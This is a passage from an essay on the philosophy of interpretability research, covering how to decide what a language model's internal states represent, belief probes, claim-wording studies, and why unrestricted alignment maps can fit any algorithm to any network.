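The test for misrepresentation also partly answers the disjunction problem. Suppose the verb feature is active on "The man with the children" and the model writes "wave". If the feature's content is "the subject is plural", it is false here, and correcting it produces "waves". If its content is "the subject or a nearby noun is plural", it is already true, so there is nothing to correct and the mistake remains unexplained. That favours "the subject is plural". But this result depends on the researcher defining success as agreement with the subject. If she had defined it as matching what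 people write, "wave" might not count as a mistake.

Harding leaves open which probes are plausible stand-ins for how the model's later layers use the state. She suggests that the probes should fit the architecture of those layers, so that only linear probes count if the layers are linear, and that they should be the simplest ones at a given level of success. She also interprets control tasks as a way to exclude probes that memorise words, on the assumption that the later layers don't do this.

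If researchers consider too few probes, they can miss that the model uses the information. The projection method of Elazar and colleagues removes only what linear probes can read, so a nonlinear probe may still recover the information afterwards. If the later layers also read grammatical number nonlinearly, the verb may not change, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number. If they include very powerful probes, hardly any intervention will satisfy the ablate condition for all of them. To choose the right probes, they would need to know how the model reads the activation, which the experiment was meant to help them learn.

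Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample of the possible readings. She also suggests looking at the effect on each later layer in turn, so that there are fewer readings to consider. She accepts that the answer may be a matter of degree. If no intervention can change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sample in which all the honest texts are also formal. A feature then fits both labels equally well, so they treat a label as belonging to a feature together with the set of contrasts behind it.

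### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation. On this account, a state represents a feature of the input or the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

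Harding wants to allow for misrepresentation so that it can explain failures, just as correct representation explains successes. Yetman replies that neither explains anything on its own. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only highways will do as well with a map that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map.

Harding could answer that her criterion only requires that a state *can* be wrong, and the highway map is wrong about the side streets. The example is a bigger problem for her test, because correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't help this driver, so by that test the map doesn't misrepresent them.

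Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain every journey through the city, not only the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, we might expect a state that stands for a plural subject to help explain the choice of "they" as a pronoun and the answer to "How many people waved?" as well as the form of the verb. This would be a useful test, because a direction that changes only the verb may stand for the verb form rather than the subject. But the test may be too strict, since replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude changed some of its answers but not the language it wrote in. If models often keep separate states for separate tasks, no single state will explain everything related to a concept.

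Without a condition on error, the disjunction problem also returns. Yetman can exclude some unwanted contents. For example, a map carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does with the map is related to ink. The same test doesn't, however, separate "the subject is plural" from "the subject or a nearby noun is plural", because the model's choice of verb is related to both.

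### Beliefs and other attitudes

To build a lie detector, researchers need to find a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: it should generally match the truth on matters where we would expect the model to know it.
- *Coherence*: its values for related statements should fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
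- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces an output.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and different candidates can do best on different standards. In Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction from statements about cities did better on accuracy than on use, while the reverse was true of the average difference between likely and unlikely text. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would have missed the weakness of one of the directions.

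Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. They reply that the goal of training doesn't determine how a system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model because the usual methods for measuring people's beliefs don't transfer. For example, we can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and offering a dollar if it turns out to be true. We can't pay a language model, and money might not affect its choice if we could.

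In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to identify whole *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

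His simplest example is a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. Both states concern temperature, but the first follows the temperature of the room, while the second determines when the heating comes on. Researchers who look only at what activates a state could easily confuse a belief with a goal. Similarly, the label on the "evil" persona vector doesn't show whether the state represents evil as a topic, an instruction or a goal of the model.

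Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a long-term aim of building systems that record all of a model's most relevant attitudes over time. He expects a model's active judgements to be in its activations and its standing beliefs to be in its weights, so a search through activations alone would miss any "beliefs" the model isn't currently using.

### From explanation to intervention

The case for choosing correlates by intervention can be put as a short argument:

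1. Researchers call a state "plural" in order to explain what the model does.
2. A state explains behaviour only if it makes a difference to it.
3. Finding out whether a state makes a difference takes an intervention.
4. So choosing which state to call "plural" takes an intervention.

The second step is Woodward's account of explanation, which fits how many people in the field describe their aims. Williams and colleagues think a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show how to change or control a phenomenon. The step also gives a sensible result for the two features in the example, since the noun feature can't explain why the model wrote "wave" if the model would have written it without that feature.

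The third step is too strong. Whether a state makes a difference depends on what would happen if it were changed, and researchers can sometimes work that out without an experiment. In the hand-built sameness network, anyone can use the weights to calculate the effect of changing a unit. So the argument shows only that the choice needs causal knowledge. In a large model, running interventions is usually the only practical way to get that knowledge.

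Even so, the argument yields only a necessary condition, because successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Intervention can rule out the noun feature as an explanation of the verb, but it can't by itself show that the verb feature should be labeled "plural" rather than "prefer verbs without -s".

We may not need a theory of content to close this gap. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* argues that neuroscience manages without one. Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, are a standard example of representation in the brain. Their firing also correlates with where the animal intends to go, since they tend to fire before it changes direction. Neuroscientists still treat the cells as representing location, and they don't simply choose whatever correlates best with the firing. The paper's explanation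 is that the notion of representation helps scientists build and understand models of the brain's causal structure. We can see how it does so without settling what representation is.

Applying this to language models would separate the two causal theories. Researchers would need an account of difference-making, and "plural" would be a convenient name for a state's place in the causal structure between plural subjects and plural verbs. I think the verb feature is the natural test case.

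Knowing the feature's causes and effects is enough to predict what an intervention will do. But to say that the feature was wrong about "The man with the children", we also need a standard for what it should have indicated. Researchers can take that standard from the task, as Harding does, without adopting a general theory of content.

### When prediction or usefulness is enough

The first step of the argument doesn't hold for every project. Someone who monitors a model for lies may only want a state that reliably indicates when the model is lying, whether or not that state affects the output. For example, the noun feature would be an excellent monitor for plural subjects even though it has no effect on the verb.

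Joshi and colleagues don't dispute this. One of their two examples of careful writing is a paper on probes that monitor a deployed system. They approve of the paper, although it relies only on observational evidence, because it makes claims about how well the probes perform, not about what the model computes.

A monitor still needs a stable connection with what it monitors, so it depends on what causes the state rather than on the state's effects, which matter for explaining the verb. Researchers can check for confounds such as the final "-s" by changing the sentence, for example from "man" to "men", and seeing whether the probe responds. This is also an intervention, but on the input rather than on the activations.

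*Pragmatic interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and others set out in 2025, is a broader challenge. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results rather than by internal measures such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Williams and colleagues defend a related view on philosophical grounds. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

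Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Several internal explanations may account for the same success, and some would fail elsewhere. Ruling those out is a problem of identifiability, and researchers must solve it to have grounds for confidence. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and SAE-based probes that fail on new kinds of data. Knowing which assumptions a method needs would let researchers predict such failures before they deploy it.

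This is a good reason to distrust success on a single proxy, but it doesn't show that usefulness is the wrong standard. A pragmatist can test the method on more varied data and reject it if it fails. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict which changes in the data will cause failures.

They also allow that different uses need different degrees of certainty about the correlate. Sorting inputs into two classes only requires recovering the activations up to an *affine* transformation (a linear map plus a shift), because this preserves any flat boundary between the classes. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. A monitor for plural subjects could therefore use a mixture of directions that would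 be useless for changing only grammatical number.

### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of causal evidence that each claim's method provides with the level that its wording suggests. For example, a probe provides evidence of association, but they coded "the model encodes number" as a counterfactual claim, two levels higher.

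The wording went beyond the method in 53.5% of the claims (95% confidence interval about 44 to 63%), usually by one level. This was about as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason. The average rate was highest in papers on circuits, at 64%, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%.

These figures are rough, partly because language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main labels with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then classified the same claims independently. Their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models, and Opus found a gap in only 42% when given a fixed prompt.

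The overall rate also depends on the coding rules, which counted a cautious phrase such as "may encode" the same as "encodes" and counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists. The rate fell to 47% when the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording. They warn against using the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

The count also presupposes a view about content, because the codebook treats "represents" and "encodes" as counterfactual claims. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, a good probe can support "this state represents number", and many of the gaps disappear. If a state represents something only when the rest of the model uses that information, the same sentence requires evidence of use. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its checklist for other researchers gives "X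 encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by writing "a probe can read the subject's number from this state" or "changing this state changes the verb", since neither sentence depends on a theory of content.

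## What full access settles and what it leaves open

Neuroscientists can record only a fraction of the cells in a human brain, and they can rarely change one cell without disturbing others. Anyone who downloads an open language model can read any activation and set it to any value. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine having the same access to brains and ask how much work would remain before we could explain thought and behaviour. They note that many authors have expected a great deal.

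With full access to a language model, researchers can find out what almost any particular change would do, but that doesn't determine which state should be called "plural". To label a state that way, they need a mapping from activations to concepts, and if any mapping is allowed, nearly every network can be matched to every algorithm for its task.

### Four levels of access

What a researcher can find out about a system depends on what she can do to it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. Each level of access in the table below lets the researcher do something more.

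| Access | What she can do | What she can select |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Choose inputs and observe outputs | No internal state, though she can reject algorithms that predict the wrong outputs |
| Partial recordings | Also read some internal states | States that stand out in a probe, an average difference or a learned dictionary |
| All activations | Also read and set any state | States that pass ablation, patching or an alignment search, and circuits |
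| Weights and training history | Also calculate effects, compare earlier versions of the model and search its training data | The same candidates, with evidence about how they work and how they arose |

Behaviour alone can rule out an algorithm but can't identify a correlate. For example, the three algorithms for the sameness task all give the same answers. Mistakes can be more informative than successes. A model that writes "wave" more often after "The man with the children" than after "The man with the child" must be sensitive to the nearby noun. Mathematical results known as *internal model principles* show that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding structure inside it. Such a result might guarantee that something in the model depends on the subject's number, but researchers would still have to find it.

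A researcher with partial recordings can train probes but can't conclude much when they fail. If she records 200 of a layer's 2,048 coordinates and the probe fails, the information may be in the other 1,848. Even a successful probe may have found a state that only correlates with an unrecorded one that affects the model's behaviour. Researchers can intervene on brains, but stimulating a region usually changes many cells at once, so it is hard to test one direction without also changing neighbouring ones.

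Full control over activations lets a researcher rerun a language model on exactly the same prompt with a different activation at "man" and see which verb it writes, an experiment nobody can do on a person's brain. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless warn that claims about what a model would have done on a given prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their warning applies best to claims about concepts. A single run shows whether a particular set of 2,048 new numbers would have produced "waves". But to find out whether the model would have written "waves" if it had represented the subject as singular, a researcher must first choose a correlate, so that she can decide which change to the activation amounts to representing the subject as singular.

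With the weights, a researcher can calculate effects that she would otherwise have to measure. Training history can also matter, because on some theories it determines what a state is about. In principle, two networks could have identical weights even though one learned them from text and the other got them by chance. Every intervention would have the same effect in both, so a researcher with complete control over the activations and weights couldn't tell which one had been trained. On Millikan's theory, states get their content from functions, which come from a history of selection or learning, so only the trained network's states represent anything. If content depends only on present causes and effects, the two networks represent the same things, and their history is at most evidence of what those things are.

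### Complete data about a microprocessor

Geiger, Harding and Icard count Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording among those who doubt that better access would be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They could record every transistor at every moment and compare their findings with what engineers know about how the chip works. The chip's "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

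In one experiment, Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking which of three games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because only that game needed the general operation they helped perform, such as adding two numbers. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like this might wrongly conclude that they specialise in that game. In another experiment, the activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their connection with the picture was very indirect. The methods found real structure in the data, but they didn't recover the engineers' description of the chip as a set of parts, such as registers and an adder, that work together.

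It is easy to make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose that removing an attention head ruins subject–verb agreement but doesn't affect performance on two other tasks. The head might carry grammatical number, or it might copy whatever information is at the subject, and the other two tasks might not need any copying. To tell which, a researcher would have to test a task that requires a different fact about the subject, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

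The study is weaker evidence against methods based on swaps. Jonas and Kording mostly recorded transistors and removed them. They didn't test a hypothesis about how an adder works by swapping one of its inputs between two runs and checking for the predicted effect. An engineer could do this and would probably find the adder, but only because she already knows what an adder is. Someone who had never thought of one wouldn't know which hypothesis to test, even with every measurement she could ask for.

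### A circuit with a known answer

The microprocessor was useful because its workings were already known. Interpretability researchers can get the same advantage by building their own systems. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations, and Sun and Toneva did it with small transformers that implement known algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard's second circuit for the sameness task is small enough to check by hand, and it shows how a researcher with full access can get a perfect score for the wrong algorithm.

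In this circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes in a single step. Nothing else in the circuit uses D₁, so it doesn't affect the output. The hypothesis being tested is the two-step algorithm, which finds B₁ and B₂ and then compares them.

Take an input in which neither pair matches, so that the right answer is "same". In the circuit, D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are both 0. Now import B₁ = 1 from an input whose first pair matches. The algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and its answer changes to "different". A researcher can try to produce the same change in the circuit in two ways:

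1. *Change D₁ directly.* She sets D₁ to 1. The output still copies D₂, which is still 1, so the circuit answers "same". The prediction fails, and she correctly concludes that D₁ plays no part in the answer.
2. *Translate first.* She defines B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal. The state (D₁, D₂) = (0, 1) becomes (B₁, B₂) = (0, 0). She changes B₁ to get (1, 0) and translates back. D₁ is now 1, and D₂ has to differ from it, so D₂ becomes 0. The circuit answers "different", as the algorithm predicts.

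The second method works for every swap, but only because translating back changes D₂. The experimenter's formula combines the new first relation with the old second one, which is the step the circuit was supposed to perform. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe the intervention as a change of rules. To hold B₁ at 1, the researcher fixes D₁ at 1 and gives D₂ a new rule, which is to compute whether the second pair matches. The circuit has no separate part that computes this, so the researcher has to add one.

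They conclude from this that, in such a circuit, the vehicle of "the first pair matches" must be an operation that puts the circuit into the right condition, rather than a set of states. They hold that with vehicles of this kind the circuit satisfies all three of Harding's criteria, but they recognise that many people would refuse to say that it carries out the two-step algorithm.

### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

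A translation of this kind exists for far more than one small circuit. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

1. *The inputs form a list.* We could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. *Every layer keeps different inputs apart.* No two inputs produce the same activations.
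3. *Every output is reachable from every layer.* For each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations leads the network to produce it.
4. *The network is big enough.* It has neurons to pair with the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. *The network solves the task.*

The second and third are the most demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. A language model could violate the third if its last step cannot make every token in a large vocabulary the most probable one, but in practice models seem able to produce all of them.

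A layer with only two coordinates illustrates the proof. Each sentence gets a number, so "The man with the children" is sentence 1 and "The men" is sentence 2. The alignment map converts the activation for sentence 1 into (1, 1), the activation for sentence 2 into (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate is assigned to the algorithm's variable and the second is spare. Since the first coordinate identifies the sentence, anyone can look up the value the variable should have.

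Replacing the first coordinate of sentence 1 with that of sentence 2 gives (2, 1), which no sentence produces. Before the run can continue, the map has to turn (2, 1) back into an ordinary activation, and the definition doesn't restrict which one. We can therefore work out which verb the algorithm predicts for this swap and choose an activation that makes the later layers output that verb. Infinitely many activations produce each output, so we can always choose one we haven't used, which keeps the map reversible. Repeating this for every combination gives an IIA of 100%.

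The same trick works for absurd algorithms. Let Q be "yes" if exactly one of these is true: the subject is plural, or the text so far has an even number of words. The algorithm then writes a plural verb if exactly one of these is true: Q is "yes", or the text has an even number of words. The number of words cancels out, so this algorithm always picks the correct verb. But it makes a different prediction about the swap:

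| The algorithm's variable | Value in "The men" | Predicted verb in sentence 1 after the swap | Where the map sends (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's number | plural | "wave" | to an activation that produces "wave" |
| Q | no | "waves" | to an activation that produces "waves" |

The same network now matches both algorithms perfectly, with a different map for each. The later layers only turn an activation into a verb, and the person who built the map has already worked out which verb it should be.

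Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting. The map relies on perfect information about the network's states and structure, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. They therefore tested how easily training finds overfitted maps.

### Experiments on untrained networks

An untrained network is another system with a known answer, because its weights are random and it hasn't learned the algorithm. If a method reports a perfect match, the match must come from something other than a learned algorithm. This case is also harder than those the theorem covers, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task.

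Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used the original neurons unchanged. The second was the usual rotation, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can compute a complicated function and then undo it exactly. They could make the third more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

On the sameness task, the most powerful maps reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of a small untrained network, compared with the roughly 50% expected from swapping a state that has no effect. As the network learned the task, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

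They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". In the algorithm, one variable records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and the answer is the other person. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. The powerful maps nevertheless matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size. The maps did less well on the two smallest models after training, possibly because these models' activations come to lie mostly along a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

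The 410-million-parameter model began to answer correctly at about training step 3,000. A map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

A network that gives wrong answers can still match an algorithm that gives right ones, because IIA counts only the outputs after a swap. Without a swap, the map translates an activation and then translates it back, so the network gives its usual wrong answer. A swap creates a new combination, which the map can send to whatever activation produces the right name. Training can therefore teach the map, rather than the network, to do the task. Rotations have some of this problem too, since they sometimes reached an IIA above the network's own accuracy.

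Geiger, Harding and Icard find these experiments somewhat reassuring. They say that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the necessary interventions and couldn't extract them from networks with several layers. This is hard to reconcile with the results. The July 2025 abstract already reports an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised language models, and the powerful maps achieved almost perfect IIA in all three layers of the trained sameness network.

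Two other results fit their description better. For the algorithm that only stores the first object's identity, no map did much better than 50%, although the network's activations seemed to contain that identity. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map wasn't powerful enough. In the second result, a map that they trained on one set of names had a low IIA on sentences with entirely different names. It still worked on new sentences with names from its training set, so holding out sentences at random wouldn't have exposed the problem. Researchers who train probes run the same risk if the nouns they test on also appear in the training data.

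### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's answer

Philosophers debated an earlier version of this problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against the idea that a physical system performs a computation whenever we can map its states onto those of a program. Searle claimed that, by that standard, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of its moving molecules has the same structure as the program.

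By Putnam's argument, a rock runs every three-step program. One such program reads a plural subject, stores "plural" and writes "wave". The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its state in the first second "reads a plural subject", in the next "stores 'plural'", and in the third "writes 'wave'". Each step of the program then has a counterpart in the rock, in the right order. The same method works for any other three-step program.

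David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also capture what would happen under other conditions. In a genuine implementation, a different input or stored value would lead to the corresponding different output. The rock's labels cover only the sequence that occurred, not what would have happened if the subject had been singular. Chalmers also required the states to have parts. In his *combinatorial state automata*, a state is a list of separate values. The physical system must have a suitable part for each value, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror the program.

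Causal abstraction turns both of Chalmers's demands into an exact test. It requires the right result for every intervention in a chosen set, and it gives each variable its own part of the system. Even so, Sutter and colleagues' theorem produces a match for any algorithm. Their map meets the first demand because it already contains the right result for every swap. It meets the second because each variable has its own part of the *translated* network. In the example with numbered sentences, the algorithm's variable has its own coordinate, but that coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer in an arbitrarily complicated way.

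A researcher could keep the theorem from applying by letting only parts of the original network, such as groups of neurons, stand for a concept. This seems too strict, because it would exclude most of what interpretability researchers have found, including the rotation that fitted the trained sameness network. So researchers have to allow some translation, and they need a reason to stop before it becomes a lookup table.

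### Allowing only simple maps

Researchers usually go no further than linear maps. One argument for this limit is that later components can easily use information that is linearly available. An attention head starts by multiplying a rescaled activation by a matrix, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for fitting linear maps between brain recordings and computational models, but they disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

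It's harder to show that the restriction is correct. Sutter and colleagues point out that if a method only looks for linear subspaces, we can't use its results to test whether the network stores concepts linearly. We could instead compare different kinds of map, as they did with Pythia. There, the fit of rotations followed the model's accuracy, while complex maps fitted at every stage. They say this inclines them to believe the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify it formally, and they compare the situation to the unresolved dispute over how complex a probe should be. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the concept is encoded linearly, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

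With full access, a researcher can do better than choosing a class of functions in advance, because she can examine what the later layers read. This follows Harding's suggestion that probes should fit the layers that follow. In the one-step circuit, no later part uses D₁, so none could be comparing it with D₂. This is a problem for the translation in addition to the nonlinearity of "D₁ and D₂ are equal". If the circuit did contain a component that compared the two and passed on the result, the same nonlinear function would be a reasonable description of what the circuit does, and a rule that allowed only linear maps would be wrong to reject it.

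This suggests checking any complicated map by tracing how the state it produces after a swap affects the later layers. If the map picks out a variable that the network uses, the swapped state should affect the same components as an ordinary plural subject does, and in the same way. A lookup map only has to get the final verb right, so it might send (2, 1) to an activation that produces "wave" by a route the model never uses on real sentences. The check isn't conclusive, because someone could train the map to reproduce the normal route too, but the map would then have to match many more measurements.

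### Accepting the map as a means of control

Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider a more favorable response to the theorem. On Woodward's account, good explanations show us how to manipulate and control things. The proof shows how to do this for the network, because for every change to a variable in the algorithm, it specifies a change to the network that has the predicted result. These changes are also modular, so a researcher can alter the first pair's relation without altering the second's. She could then control a network using ideas like "same shape" instead of long lists of activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard are therefore inclined to accept a match under any translation as sufficient for implementing an algorithm, though they also ask what would justify disagreeing.

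This kind of control is too easy to get. The theorem's third assumption already guarantees that, for each output, some activation produces it. Anyone who can set activations freely can therefore make the model write "wave" at any time, whether or not the model has a state for grammatical number. The lookup map adds a rule, taken from the algorithm, for when to do so. With the Pythia models, the map gave researchers the same control over a network that had learned nothing. That control did not explain why the network behaved as it did on its own.

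Geiger, Harding and Icard also note that the interventions may be too complex for anyone to calculate or carry out, in which case we might hesitate to call the result a causal explanation. Woodward requires only that an intervention be possible in principle, so someone who rejects the map for this reason is applying a stricter standard than his.

### Requiring predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the purpose of explanations gives a better reason to distinguish between maps. Researchers see a model's behaviour on a small sample of inputs and want an explanation that helps them predict what it will do on others. The task itself is usually open-ended too. For example, nobody has a complete list of the sentences in which subject–verb agreement matters.

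They return to the sameness task to explain this. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces have the same expression, and she correctly judges whether these two relations agree. We might explain her success by saying she uses the two-step algorithm. If so, and if she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, we'd conclude that the state we identified represents, at most, sameness within some limited domain.

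A lookup map does badly on this test because it has no entry for a sentence that wasn't on its list. A learned map that partly memorises its examples has the same problem to a lesser degree, as with the new names. A map that identifies a state the model uses can work on inputs that played no part in the search, because the model itself enters the right state when it processes them. For grammatical number, a researcher could search for the subspace using sentences about people, then test swaps on sentences with animals, irregular plurals and invented nouns.

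There is some evidence that matches with simple maps have this predictive value. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), by Huang, Tao and colleagues, which used only linear maps. In one task they describe, a model has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Variables that the researchers had located in the model helped to predict how it would behave on such variants, including some on which other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it handled the new input with an algorithm it already used.

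This approach also uses the model's mistakes. On an unfamiliar sentence, the model may fail to put the subject's number into the usual state. A good correlate should then have the wrong value, or none, and researchers should be able to predict from it that the model will choose the wrong verb.

Researchers can prefer some maps because they predict behaviour better, without assuming that linearity is special. If linear maps keep predicting behaviour on new inputs, that is evidence for using them. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the best restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks. They think researchers will need to understand how a system learns before they can tell which restriction suits it, which makes access to training history important. Some evidence suggests that networks begin to generalise when a general algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers in their hidden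 layers. A researcher with saved versions of a model from training could check whether her candidate for "plural" starts to affect the verb at about the time the model starts to handle nouns it has rarely seen.

But generalisation comes in degrees, and researchers have to decide which new inputs count. A direction that works for "dogs" and "children" might fail for "scissors", which refers to one object but takes a plural verb. That failure would count against the direction as a correlate of *grammatical* number, but we'd expect it from a correlate of the number of objects. The researcher can measure how the direction behaves with "scissors", but she still has to say which of the two concepts she was looking for.

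Several candidates may also pass every test anyone has thought of. In the model with two redundant heads, either head would still predict the verb for new nouns. A researcher who has tested both heads separately and together can stop looking for a single correlate and report that the model has two.
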